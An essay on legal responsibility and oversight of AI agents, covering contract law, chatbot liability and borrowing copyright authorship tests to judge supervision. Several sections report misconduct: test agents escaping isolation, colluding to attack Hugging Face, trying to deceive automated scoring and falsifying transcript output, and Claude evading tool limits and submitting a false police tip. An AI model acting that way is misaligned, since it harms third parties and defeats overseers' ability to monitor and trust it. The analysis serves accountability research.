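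Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has replaced many of these requests with an automated reviewer. Permissions set in advance cover most actions, and a program called a classifier sorts those that need more judgement into acceptable and risky. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and sends the agent an explanation, so the agent can often find a safer way to continue. Only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at all. In the other 93%, people contribute to safety mostly by choosing the rules.

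That may be a sensible use of people's attention, since a user who gets one request a day will probably read it more carefully than one who gets 60. But it depends on the classifier flagging the actions that matter, and on the agent changing course when blocked rather than looking for another route to the same forbidden result.

These numbers all come, directly or second-hand, from companies that sell programming agents. Programmers can often test an agent's work by running it and can usually restore an earlier version, so their habits may be a poor guide to how people supervise an agent that spends money or sends letters. Researchers would get better evidence by planting a few harmful requests, much as the mammogram study planted wrong suggestions.

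### Contracts that nobody read

American contract law addressed unattended software long before Claude Code. Every state except New York has adopted some form of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without a person's review. This definition easily covers a website that sells concert tickets, and it seems to cover Dana's AI agent too.

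Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, so the section requires no human control over the particular deal. A person can also form a contract with an electronic agent. The official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool, whose user is generally responsible for the results. They also say that artificial intelligence might let such programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", in which case courts may interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

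So Dana can't escape the order for 6,000 bags just by proving she never saw it. UETA leaves the terms of the contract, and most questions about mistakes, to ordinary contract law. Her best argument would be that the seller knew or should have known that a small bakery didn't want $150,000 worth of flour. UETA lets individuals undo some errors they make when dealing with another party's electronic agent, if the agent gave them no chance to correct the error. That rule would help a customer who typed an extra zero on the seller's website, but not Dana, because her own agent made the mistake.

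In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal held that Quoine had no right to reverse automated trades made on its platform. After a fault on the platform, trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether B2C2 had known of a mistake, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when writing its trading program, because the program always gave the same output for the same input. The dissenting judge would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

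The majority's approach is hard to apply to an AI agent, because the agent's developer didn't write a rule for buying flour and probably didn't know about Dana's bakery. The dissent's question is easier to answer, since any flour merchant who looked at the order would suspect an error.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 that is closer to the dissent. If the parties have agreed on how to attribute an automated system's actions, their agreement applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. Under a separate article, the other party can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

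Under these rules, the order would count as Dana's, but the seller might not be able to enforce it. The seller could probably enforce an order for 90 bags, because it would have no reason to be suspicious. This division of risk seems fair, since Dana chose to use the agent and could have set a spending limit, while the seller is in a good position to notice an absurd order. But the model law has no force until a country adopts it, and it governs dealings between the parties to a contract. It doesn't determine whether Dana can recover her loss from the company that developed the agent.

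### Air Canada's chatbot and a defence that California barred

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia had to decide who was responsible for a chatbot's bad advice. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot on Air Canada's website said passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. The chatbot linked to another page on the site, which correctly said they couldn't. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot.

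The tribunal said Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

No employee had approved the chatbot's answer, and the tribunal didn't require such approval. But the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly and corrected errors quickly would have a better defence. Control is therefore relevant to whether the company was careless, but not to whether the chatbot's words were the company's. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning on the second point is convincing, because a customer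 can't tell which parts of a website the company stands behind.

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant is not automatically liable, because the law preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

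Under AB 316, a defendant cannot argue that the agent acted by itself, but may still be able to argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. The barred argument can be very close to permitted ones like this, and a good lawyer will try to present it as one. The law still makes a difference, because the defendant has to discuss what people knew and did instead of only pointing to the agent's independence.

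| Rule | Who answers | Does it require human control over the act? |
|---|---|---|
| UETA section 14 and its comments | Generally the person using the electronic agent | No |
| UNCITRAL model law | The person using the system, unless the parties agreed otherwise | No, but the other party can't always rely on a surprising act |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | The company whose chatbot gave the advice | No, but the claimant had to show a lack of reasonable care |
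| AB 316 | Nobody automatically | No, and the defendant can't rely on the AI's autonomy |

The best reason to assign responsibility without requiring control is that requiring it would reward people for not reviewing what their agents do. If Dana were bound only by orders she had reviewed, she could keep the good bargains her agent found and disown the bad ones. The main objection is that the person closest to the agent may have had no practical way to prevent the harm, like the operators in Elish's account of moral crumple zones. Letting Dana claim against the developer if a defect caused the order would answer much of that objection, though the developer's terms of service may limit what she can recover.

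### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Agents in the test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 of them had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

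Hugging Face said the agents were trying to get the test answers, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so they could deceive it. METR also found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. So on the available evidence, no person ordered the attack or approved a plan for it.

People at OpenAI chose the conditions in which the agents ran. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the company gave the agents some tasks that may have been impossible, allowed them far more computing effort than its customers can buy, and ran the models without the safeguards it uses in its public products. OpenAI has not disclosed the exact prompt, which matters for attribution because the company would bear more responsibility if it told the agents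 to succeed at any cost than if it told them to stop at the edge of the test environment.

Monitoring was the only form of supervision that could have stopped the attack once it began. The dates show how poorly it worked:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July | OpenAI started the tests that led to the attack |
| 11–13 July | The attack reached its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
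| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to check whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility |

For several days, OpenAI was asking about an attack without knowing that its own agents had carried it out. Any power to interrupt the agents was useless during that time because OpenAI didn't know there was anything to interrupt. Once it had the evidence, OpenAI quickly acknowledged that the agents were its own, so there is no factual dispute about whose agents carried out the attack.

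### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it misled the public about its safeguards.

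Bonta told reporters that he rejected the idea of passing "the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). AB 316 is based on the same view, but the suit's two claims rest on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. AB 316 would probably matter more if Hugging Face or one of its customers sued OpenAI for damages in California.

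Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. This may be a fair complaint about whom California chose to sue, but using it as a defence could hurt OpenAI, because it would then be hard to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

OpenAI has a better argument that knowing about a general risk is different from foreseeing this event. It might have known that agents sometimes cheat on tests without expecting hundreds of them to cooperate in attacking another company. But Forlini reports that activity leading up to the breach began in May, and OpenAI admitted that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to a quicker response. A court would need to consider those signals as they looked at the time.

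METR's report is strong evidence about what the agents did, but it can't settle whether OpenAI had taken enough care. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking remedies including court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a trivial sum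 for OpenAI. Counting each misleading statement to each customer as a violation could produce a far larger penalty. The court orders might matter more than either penalty because they could change how OpenAI tests its models.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes a set of less serious incidents in which the company's model Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, got around a restriction on data, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. The last two kinds of incident show that a restriction is not always enough to stop a model.

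On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's assignment was to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. Police objected that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

Someone at Anthropic decided to let a model carry out tasks on random live webpages, many of which contain forms, though nobody there chose the police site or wrote the false tip. It was easy to foresee that the model would eventually submit a form, even if nobody could have predicted which one. Letting the model read pages but not submit anything would have prevented the tip. The case for holding Anthropic responsible therefore looks strong, although a claimant would still have to prove some harm. Anthropic's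 own assessment is that the real-world impact of these cases is minimal.

| Statement | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Established, and OpenAI accepts it |
| About 700 agents took part | METR's finding from messages and transcripts |
| OpenAI took about a week to discover its agents' role | OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | California alleges that OpenAI admitted this |
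| The attack was foreseeable and OpenAI misled the public | Alleged, with no court ruling |
| Claude submitted a false tip to the police | Established by Anthropic's disclosure |

A proposed federal law, the SAFE AI Act, could make it easier for victims of such incidents to sue. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). Depending on the final wording, a victim might no longer have to prove that the developer should have foreseen the action. The proposal is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

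### Logs of what agents did

All these disputes depend on records of the agent's actions. In Dana's case, different parts of the log would answer different questions:

| Question | Useful record |
|---|---|
| Did her agent place the order? | The order, with its time and account |
| Did she approve it? | The request she saw and her response |
| Did it exceed her instructions? | Her prompt and the permissions in force |
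| Should the seller have noticed the mistake? | The agent's messages to the seller, and her earlier orders |
| Did a defect in the agent cause it? | The model version and the full sequence of actions |

A record of Dana's 60 actions would fit on a few pages, but AI developers have far too many records for people to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The fourth was in a set of transcripts from tests with internet access that the search had missed.

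Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. A person reading one transcript a minute for eight hours a day would need about 19,000 days to review them. Using a model is the only practical way to search records on this scale, but the evidence about an agent's conduct then passes through a system similar to the agent before any person sees it. METR had the same problem with about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it called "often-unreliable".

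Agents may also tamper with the records. Greenblatt reports that more than 7% of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation contained deliberately falsified output. The examples the investigators saw were small and easy to notice, and they found no case of an agent successfully altering the original record behind the transcripts. Still, a log is much better evidence if it is written by a separate system that the agent cannot access.

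Courts and outside investigators can only use logs that companies keep and share. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that AI companies record incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. But what a company discloses can be used against it. California's complaint uses OpenAI's admissions this way, while also accusing the company of withholding details of other incidents. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. A legal duty to keep and disclose these logs would reduce the advantage of staying silent, because a company could no longer avoid scrutiny by choosing not to look for incidents.

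## Whether authorship tests can judge oversight of agents

A complete log shows what an agent did and what its user saw, but someone still has to decide whether the user supervised it properly. Courts and regulators have little practice in judging this for AI agents. Copyright offices, on the other hand, have spent several years working out how much control people have over what machines produce, and an institution might want to borrow their tests. The argument for doing so has three steps:

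1. Authorship tests measure how much control a person had over a machine's output.
2. To judge whether someone oversaw an AI agent properly, an institution must measure how much control that person had over the agent's actions.
3. So institutions can use authorship tests to judge oversight.

Only some authorship tests measure control. The U.S. Copyright Office looks for control over expression, but India's Registrar found that Stephen Thaler had caused the creation of a picture whose composition he did not control. Patent law requires a definite idea in the inventor's mind, which someone can have without touching a machine. An institution that wants to borrow a test of control would therefore need the U.S. copyright test or a similar one.

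Judging oversight also requires some measure of control, but of a different kind. An author must have determined something in the work, whereas a competent person who watches an agent do a whole job correctly, ready to stop it, has overseen it well without affecting the result. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act accordingly lists what overseers must be able to do, such as override an output. To judge oversight, an investigator has to work out what would have happened if the agent had gone wrong.

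The conclusion doesn't follow, because "control" means determining details in one premise and being able to prevent harm in the other. When Dana, the bakery owner, sets a $2,000 spending limit, she prevents an order for 6,000 bags of flour without determining any details of an order for 60.

Copyright also deals with expression, while oversight deals with consequences. The two flour orders differ by two zeros, which a copyright examiner would consider trivial, but at $25 a bag they cost Dana $148,500. The agent's emails to the supplier contain far more expression, yet their wording hardly matters to her.

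The proposal is more promising in a weaker form, in which institutions would borrow copyright's tools for finding out what a person contributed but not its thresholds for authorship.

### A comparison in the opposite direction

Few papers compare authorship with oversight directly. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) covers authorship, inventorship and liability for AI agents together, and observes that increasing autonomy complicates any standard based on meaningful human control. Cao's *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) offers a closer comparison, but it applies an oversight standard to authorship rather than an authorship standard to oversight. It uses the definition of meaningful human control that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote for autonomous systems to assess art made with AI.

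Cao argues that neither the number of prompts nor the final choice among outputs settles who the author is. One person may enter many prompts and only react to what the system offers. Another may leave all the drawing to the system but decide the theme, the structure and the standards for judging the result. What matters to Cao is whether the person's reasons shaped the work, which requires that:

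- the person's reasons can develop during the work;
- the person evaluates new reasons instead of passively absorbing the system's suggestions;
- a change in those reasons makes a difference to what happens next;
- the person can reject the system's direction and start one it did not offer.

The requirement that reasons make a difference is meant to catch creators who see a lucky result and say they had intended it. It would also be useful for judging overseers. If an overseer says after an accident that they had been watching for that danger, an investigator can check whether they acted when earlier signs of it appeared.

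However, Cao had to change the definition to fit creative work. The original tracking condition suits reasons that people have in advance, such as treating a heart attack before a sprained wrist, whereas artists often discover what they want while working. If an unexpected output leads an artist to change course, the artist may have had a good idea, but an overseer who does the same may be showing automation bias. Cao also writes that control in creative work is not mainly for "safety" or "accountability", which are the main purposes of overseeing an agent. Adapting an authorship test to the oversight of agents would require changes at least as large as Cao's.

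### Dana's second bakery

In a hypothetical case, Dana tells her agent to equip a second bakery. Her only rule is that it must ask before making any single payment over $500. The agent takes 200 actions and asks for approval 12 times. She approves each request in about five seconds, or about one minute in total.

In one of the other 188 actions, the agent accepts a delivery service's terms, which commit Dana to 24 months at $400 a month. She needs only one month, so she loses $9,200 (23 × $400). The agent doesn't ask her first because each payment is below her limit.

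An investigator could examine Dana's supervision with five tools from copyright disputes: repeating the job, dividing it into parts, looking for real choices, looking for human changes, and checking the records.

### Running the job again

The Copyright Office relied on the fact that one prompt can produce many different pictures, and a Chinese court counted it against the designer Feng that he could not generate his butterfly chairs again. To apply this test to an agent, an investigator would give it the same instruction several times and see whether it took materially the same actions. The runs would have to use simulated websites, because on real ones each run would order Dana another set of ovens. Signing a different contract would be a material difference, unlike comparing suppliers in a different order.

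If the agent signs the two-year contract in 3 of 20 runs, Dana's instruction evidently didn't settle whether it would. In a copyright claim, the variation would count against her because it would suggest that the machine made the decision. In a dispute about the loss, it wouldn't excuse anyone, and it could show that someone should have discovered the danger. If the agent signs 15% of the time, 20 trial runs have about a 96% chance of revealing the problem (1 − 0.85²⁰). If it signs 1% of the time, the chance is about 18%. It seems fair to expect the developer to run such trials before selling a purchasing agent, but not to expect a baker to run them.

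Repetition can't distinguish a reliable agent from one that makes the same mistake every time. If the agent signed the contract in all 20 runs, the cause might be its training rather than anything Dana wrote.

Even for authorship, people disagree about what repeatability proves. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes giving mathematicians no credit for anything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if they did it by hand. Cao similarly suggests that creators ask whether someone else with a similar prompt would get almost the same work. Feng was worse off because he couldn't repeat his result, while Guo's mathematician would lose credit because anyone could. Both positions make sense, since Feng had to prove how he had made the chairs and Guo wants to know whether a human was needed. But Dana would be just as responsible for starting the agent if every other baker in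 Ohio would have got the same contract.

### Sorting 200 actions

In *Zarya of the Dawn*, the Copyright Office separated what the artist had written and arranged from what Midjourney had generated. An investigator could divide the agent's job in a similar way:

| Actions | Number | Dana's part |
|---|---|---|
| Reading pages and comparing prices | 150 | She gave the general instruction |
| Sending messages, accepting terms and making payments of up to $500 | 38 | Her rule allowed them |
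| Making payments over $500 | 12 | She approved each one |

Dana approved 6% of all the agent's actions, but 12 of the 50 (24%) that affected anyone else. The second percentage is a fairer measure of her oversight, because asking her to approve every page the agent read would have protected nobody.

Sorting the actions prevents a company from describing the whole job as "human-approved" just because someone approved 12 payments. It also shows that the loss came from the 38 actions that had outside effects and no individual approval.

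Sorting can miss harm that comes from several actions together. The agent might split a $900 purchase into two $450 payments, each within the rule. The result also depends on whether the investigator counts payments or commitments. Dana's rule allowed each of the delivery contract's 24 small payments, but it arguably should have covered the contract as a single $9,600 purchase.

The division doesn't have the same legal effect for an agent's actions, though. A copyright applicant can disclaim the machine's part and keep the rest, but Dana can't disclaim the 38 actions she didn't approve, because under the official comments on UETA she is generally responsible for what her agent does.

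### Twelve quick approvals

The Copyright Office does not count picking one picture out of four toward authorship. An investigator who did treat choice as evidence of oversight would need to know whether Dana's 12 requests gave her any real alternative. The investigator would check whether she saw the supplier, the price and the terms, whether she could refuse one payment without cancelling the whole job, and whether she could tell the agent to look somewhere else. A screen with only "approve" and "cancel everything" would fail Cao's requirement that a person be able to start a direction the system did not offer.

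This tool is better than an approval rate at detecting rubber-stamped approvals. Five seconds is enough to confirm a $1,200 payment for an oven that Dana chose the day before, but not to read an unfamiliar contract. In her case, however, the investigator would be studying the wrong actions. Dana could have spent an hour on each of the 12 requests and still lost $9,200, unless one of them mentioned the delivery terms.

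Choosing well among finished results is also weak evidence that someone can supervise an agent, because it shows taste rather than foresight. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) makes the related point that a prompter's claim to copyright authorship becomes doubtful if they cannot foresee or dictate the final expression. Defenders of selection can reply that a user can judge a finished picture without having foreseen it.

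That reply works well when the person can inspect the result and discard it without harm, as in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, a hypothetical irregularity that would have affected the behaviour of prime numbers, do not exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that mathematicians have since used AI to find simpler versions. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate looking for more elementary methods, ended up with a three-page proof. He could examine each version before posting one, and a version he rejected did no harm. Dana, however, has to approve a payment before she knows how the purchase will turn out, and she may not be able to undo it.

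### What Dana changed

Jason Allen might have been able to copyright the changes he made in Photoshop, and Kent Keirsey registered his cheese picture after inpainting it more than 35 times. The equivalent for someone overseeing an agent would be refusing a request, correcting a quantity or interrupting the job. Any of these would be fairly good evidence that they were paying attention.

Dana changed nothing, but that doesn't prove she was careless. If all 12 payments were sensible, a perfect overseer would have changed nothing either. An investigator who looks only for changes during the job would overlook Dana's $500 rule, the one thing she did that restricted the agent. If regulators rewarded visible changes, companies could satisfy them by telling employees to reword a few of the agent's emails.

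### Records made at the time

The Beijing Internet Court refused to accept a later simulation as proof of how someone had made a picture of a cat pendant. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations that want to own AI output to be able to document the human contribution at the time someone makes it. For Dana's agent, the important records would be each request as she saw it, her answer, the time she took, and the rule in force.

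These records would prevent Dana from claiming later that she had forbidden long contracts, and the developer from claiming that she had approved this one. They would show that she answered in five seconds, but not what she was thinking. They also would not establish whether her supervision was good enough, since a company can keep excellent records even when its oversight is terrible.

In the pendant case, missing records counted against the person who claimed to have been in control, which was fair because that person could have kept them. But after an accident, the claimant is often an outsider, and the company that ran the agent controls any logs. If the court rejects whichever claim lacks records, the company benefits from keeping none. It would be better to count missing records against whoever should have kept them. The Amsterdam court did something close to this when it rejected Uber's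 account of its review team in Kraków for lack of proof.

### Where the tools disagree

| Tool | Result for Dana |
|---|---|
| Running the job again | Her instruction did not settle whether the agent would sign, since it did so in 3 of 20 runs |
| Dividing it into parts | She approved 24% of the actions with outside effects, but not the harmful one |
| Looking for real choices | Her 12 approvals may have been adequate for familiar payments |
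| Looking for human changes | She made none |
| Checking the records | They are complete, and show that she never saw the contract |

An investigator who relied on human changes would conclude that Dana had no control at all, and one who looked only at the choices she was offered might think she had supervised the agent adequately. The disagreement becomes more serious if the investigator uses the tools to recommend improvements:

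| What Dana could have done | Where she would look better | Would it have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Spent five minutes on each request | Choices | No |
| Corrected three of the large orders | Changes and choices | No |
| Kept notes on why she approved each payment | Records | No |
| Banned contracts longer than a month | Running the job again | Yes, if the agent obeyed |
| Required approval before the agent accepted any terms | Division into parts | Probably, if she read them |

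Dana could therefore score better on choices, changes and records and still lose $9,200. Running the job again is the most useful of the five tests, because an investigator can add the ban on long contracts and check whether the agent ever breaks it. But this mostly tests the agent and its rules, and doesn't determine whether Dana should have thought of the ban.

For that, a court would ask what a reasonably careful bakery owner would have done. The ban would have taken one sentence to write, which counts against her. In her favour, small business owners may not expect a delivery service to require a two-year commitment, and the developer could have made the agent ask about long contracts by default. Copyright law has no equivalent inquiry, because people don't need to be careful to be authors.

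### Who exaggerates and who minimises

The Copyright Office expects applicants to overstate their control, and its procedures suit that. It asks them to disclaim what the machine made, and its Review Board refused Allen's picture because he would not. Applicants can benefit from supplying evidence, as Invoke probably did with its video of the cheese picture. A defendant in a suit for damages would usually prefer to understate its control, and withholding evidence may help it. The copyright tests were not designed to find control that a person is trying to hide.

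If Dana sued the developer, each side would argue that the other had been in control. The developer would point to her rule and her 12 approvals, and Dana would say that the agent had acted without her. A court that adopted the Copyright Office's scepticism towards claims of human control would tend to favour Dana, even if she had been careless.

The scepticism is more appropriate when a company benefits from claiming that a human reviewed a decision, as a lender might to avoid the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions. The copyright tools are therefore safer for regulators checking such claims than for courts deciding who pays for an accident.

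### Why blame needs less control than credit

Even if everyone were honest about how much control they had, the amount required for authorship could be the wrong amount to require for responsibility. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that people deserve credit for a good result only if they put in effort, showed talent or made a sacrifice, but can deserve blame for a bad result merely because they were reckless or negligent. A student who hands in an exam paper written by ChatGPT deserves little credit for it. Someone who carelessly publishes false text from ChatGPT can be fully to blame for the harm, even if they put in little work.

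If a court used the authorship threshold to assign blame, it would excuse people who had done almost nothing to supervise their agents. Dana probably did too little to be the author of anything her agent wrote, but that is no reason to release her from the delivery contract.

The law already separates blame from credit. A tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's wrong answer without deciding whether anyone at the airline was the answer's author. A reader commenting on the blog post *Quick clarification on authorship* argues that whoever takes the blame for a publication's faults should also get the credit for its merits, and that an AI company wanting credit for its software's good results should accept liability for the bad ones. This is a fair demand on companies, but it doesn't show that credit and blame require the same evidence.

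Public opinion may not follow the asymmetry exactly. Cao cites research by Formosa and colleagues on AI help with creative writing, in which people attributed less authorship and less responsibility to the human writer as outside help increased. This did not depend entirely on whether the helper was a person or an AI system. The research was not about accidents, so it doesn't refute the argument about negligence, but it does suggest that some people assign less blame when they assign less credit. According to Cao, Epstein and colleagues found that describing an AI system as an autonomous agent shifted some credit and responsibility from the artist to the developer. The way a company describes its product might therefore affect how much blame the company gets.

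The asymmetry is also bad for people who supervise AI at work. Porsdam Mann and colleagues warn of "achievement gaps", in which workers oversee systems that produce good results but can't claim credit for them. The same workers can still be blamed when something goes wrong, which puts them close to Elish's moral crumple zone. Giving them authorship of the output wouldn't solve this. A rule that limits their blame to failures they had the time, information and authority to prevent would protect them better.

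### Accountability in journals

Scientific journals connect authorship to accountability more explicitly than copyright law does. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, sets four conditions, all of which an author must meet:

- contribute substantially to the design of the work or to its data;
- draft the paper or review it critically;
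- approve the final version;
- agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work.

Raising money for a research group or supervising it generally is not enough to make someone an author. Chatbots can't be authors because they can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, humans are responsible for any submitted material that AI helped produce, and failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct.

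These rules don't support using authorship to judge oversight. They make accountability one of four conditions for authorship, so every author must answer for the paper, but someone who is not an author may also have something to answer for. The head of a laboratory who only supervised a study shouldn't be listed as an author, but could still be at fault for ignoring signs that its data were false. The same applies to Dana, whose part in the job was mostly general supervision.

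### Proofs that nobody claims

Mathematicians argued for much of 2026 about whether credit and responsibility can be separated. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), published on 2 June and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, reserves both for humans. It holds a paper's human authors exclusively responsible for the correctness of its arguments, even when they used AI.

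OpenAI has treated authorship and responsibility separately. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) reports that OpenAI's paper on the Erdős unit distance problem lists "OpenAI" as its only author, and that Sebastien Bubeck, who works there, called the result an achievement of the whole company. When OpenAI later published ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science, it said that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the proof was produced. Its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and put the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check them, and the company wrote that "we take responsibility for their correctness".

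*Quick clarification on authorship* quotes a message in which one of the Leiden Declaration's authors called this a very clever and extremely political way to take "all responsibility and no credit". The post also points out that the policy conflicts with the rules of the Association for Computing Machinery, a major publisher of computer science, which require each author to be an identifiable human being who made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for the content. Neither a company nor a model can be an author, so OpenAI would have to name people to publish there.

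OpenAI's position is consistent, though it may be inconvenient for publishers. A company can vouch for an argument that none of its employees thought of, just as a food importer can vouch for cheese it didn't make. The promise also carries fairly little risk in this case, because a computer has checked the proofs. Accepting responsibility for an agent that spends other people's money would be a much larger commitment.

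Individual mathematicians do something similar. Ben Green of Oxford obtained a particularly elegant version of the Landau–Siegel proof through conversations with OpenAI's Astra model, and Quanta Magazine quotes his statement that "no human originality is claimed". Readers who found a gap in the argument would presumably still write to Green. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Under the Leiden Declaration, the mathematicians who wrote those papers are answerable for ideas they say came partly from a machine.

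*Quick clarification on authorship* describes the declaration's rule on human authorship as a political statement, not a deduction from a universal concept of the author. That is a reasonable defence, because mathematicians can decide whom to honour without affecting whether a proof is correct. Oversight is less a matter of convention, because a regulator can't give Dana the power to stop a contract she never saw by calling her an effective overseer.

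Authorship could also be redefined to be closer to oversight. *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship* (Bjerre, 2026) responds to a dispute in Denmark, where the culture minister concluded that an entrepreneur who had used AI for his autobiography had not written it himself. For Bjerre, the author is the person who can answer for a text, and AI does harm only when it erodes people's capacity to understand, evaluate, redirect and answer for the work. Those abilities are quite close to those Article 14 requires of overseers.

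Bjerre's definition would probably help Allen, who evaluated Midjourney's pictures and tried to redirect it more than 600 times. However, copyright offices don't use it, and adopting it would mean judging authors by a standard of oversight instead of the reverse. A court also couldn't use it to decide who should pay for Dana's delivery contract. She had no chance to evaluate the contract or redirect the agent before it signed, but she would probably still be bound under the ordinary rules for electronic agents.
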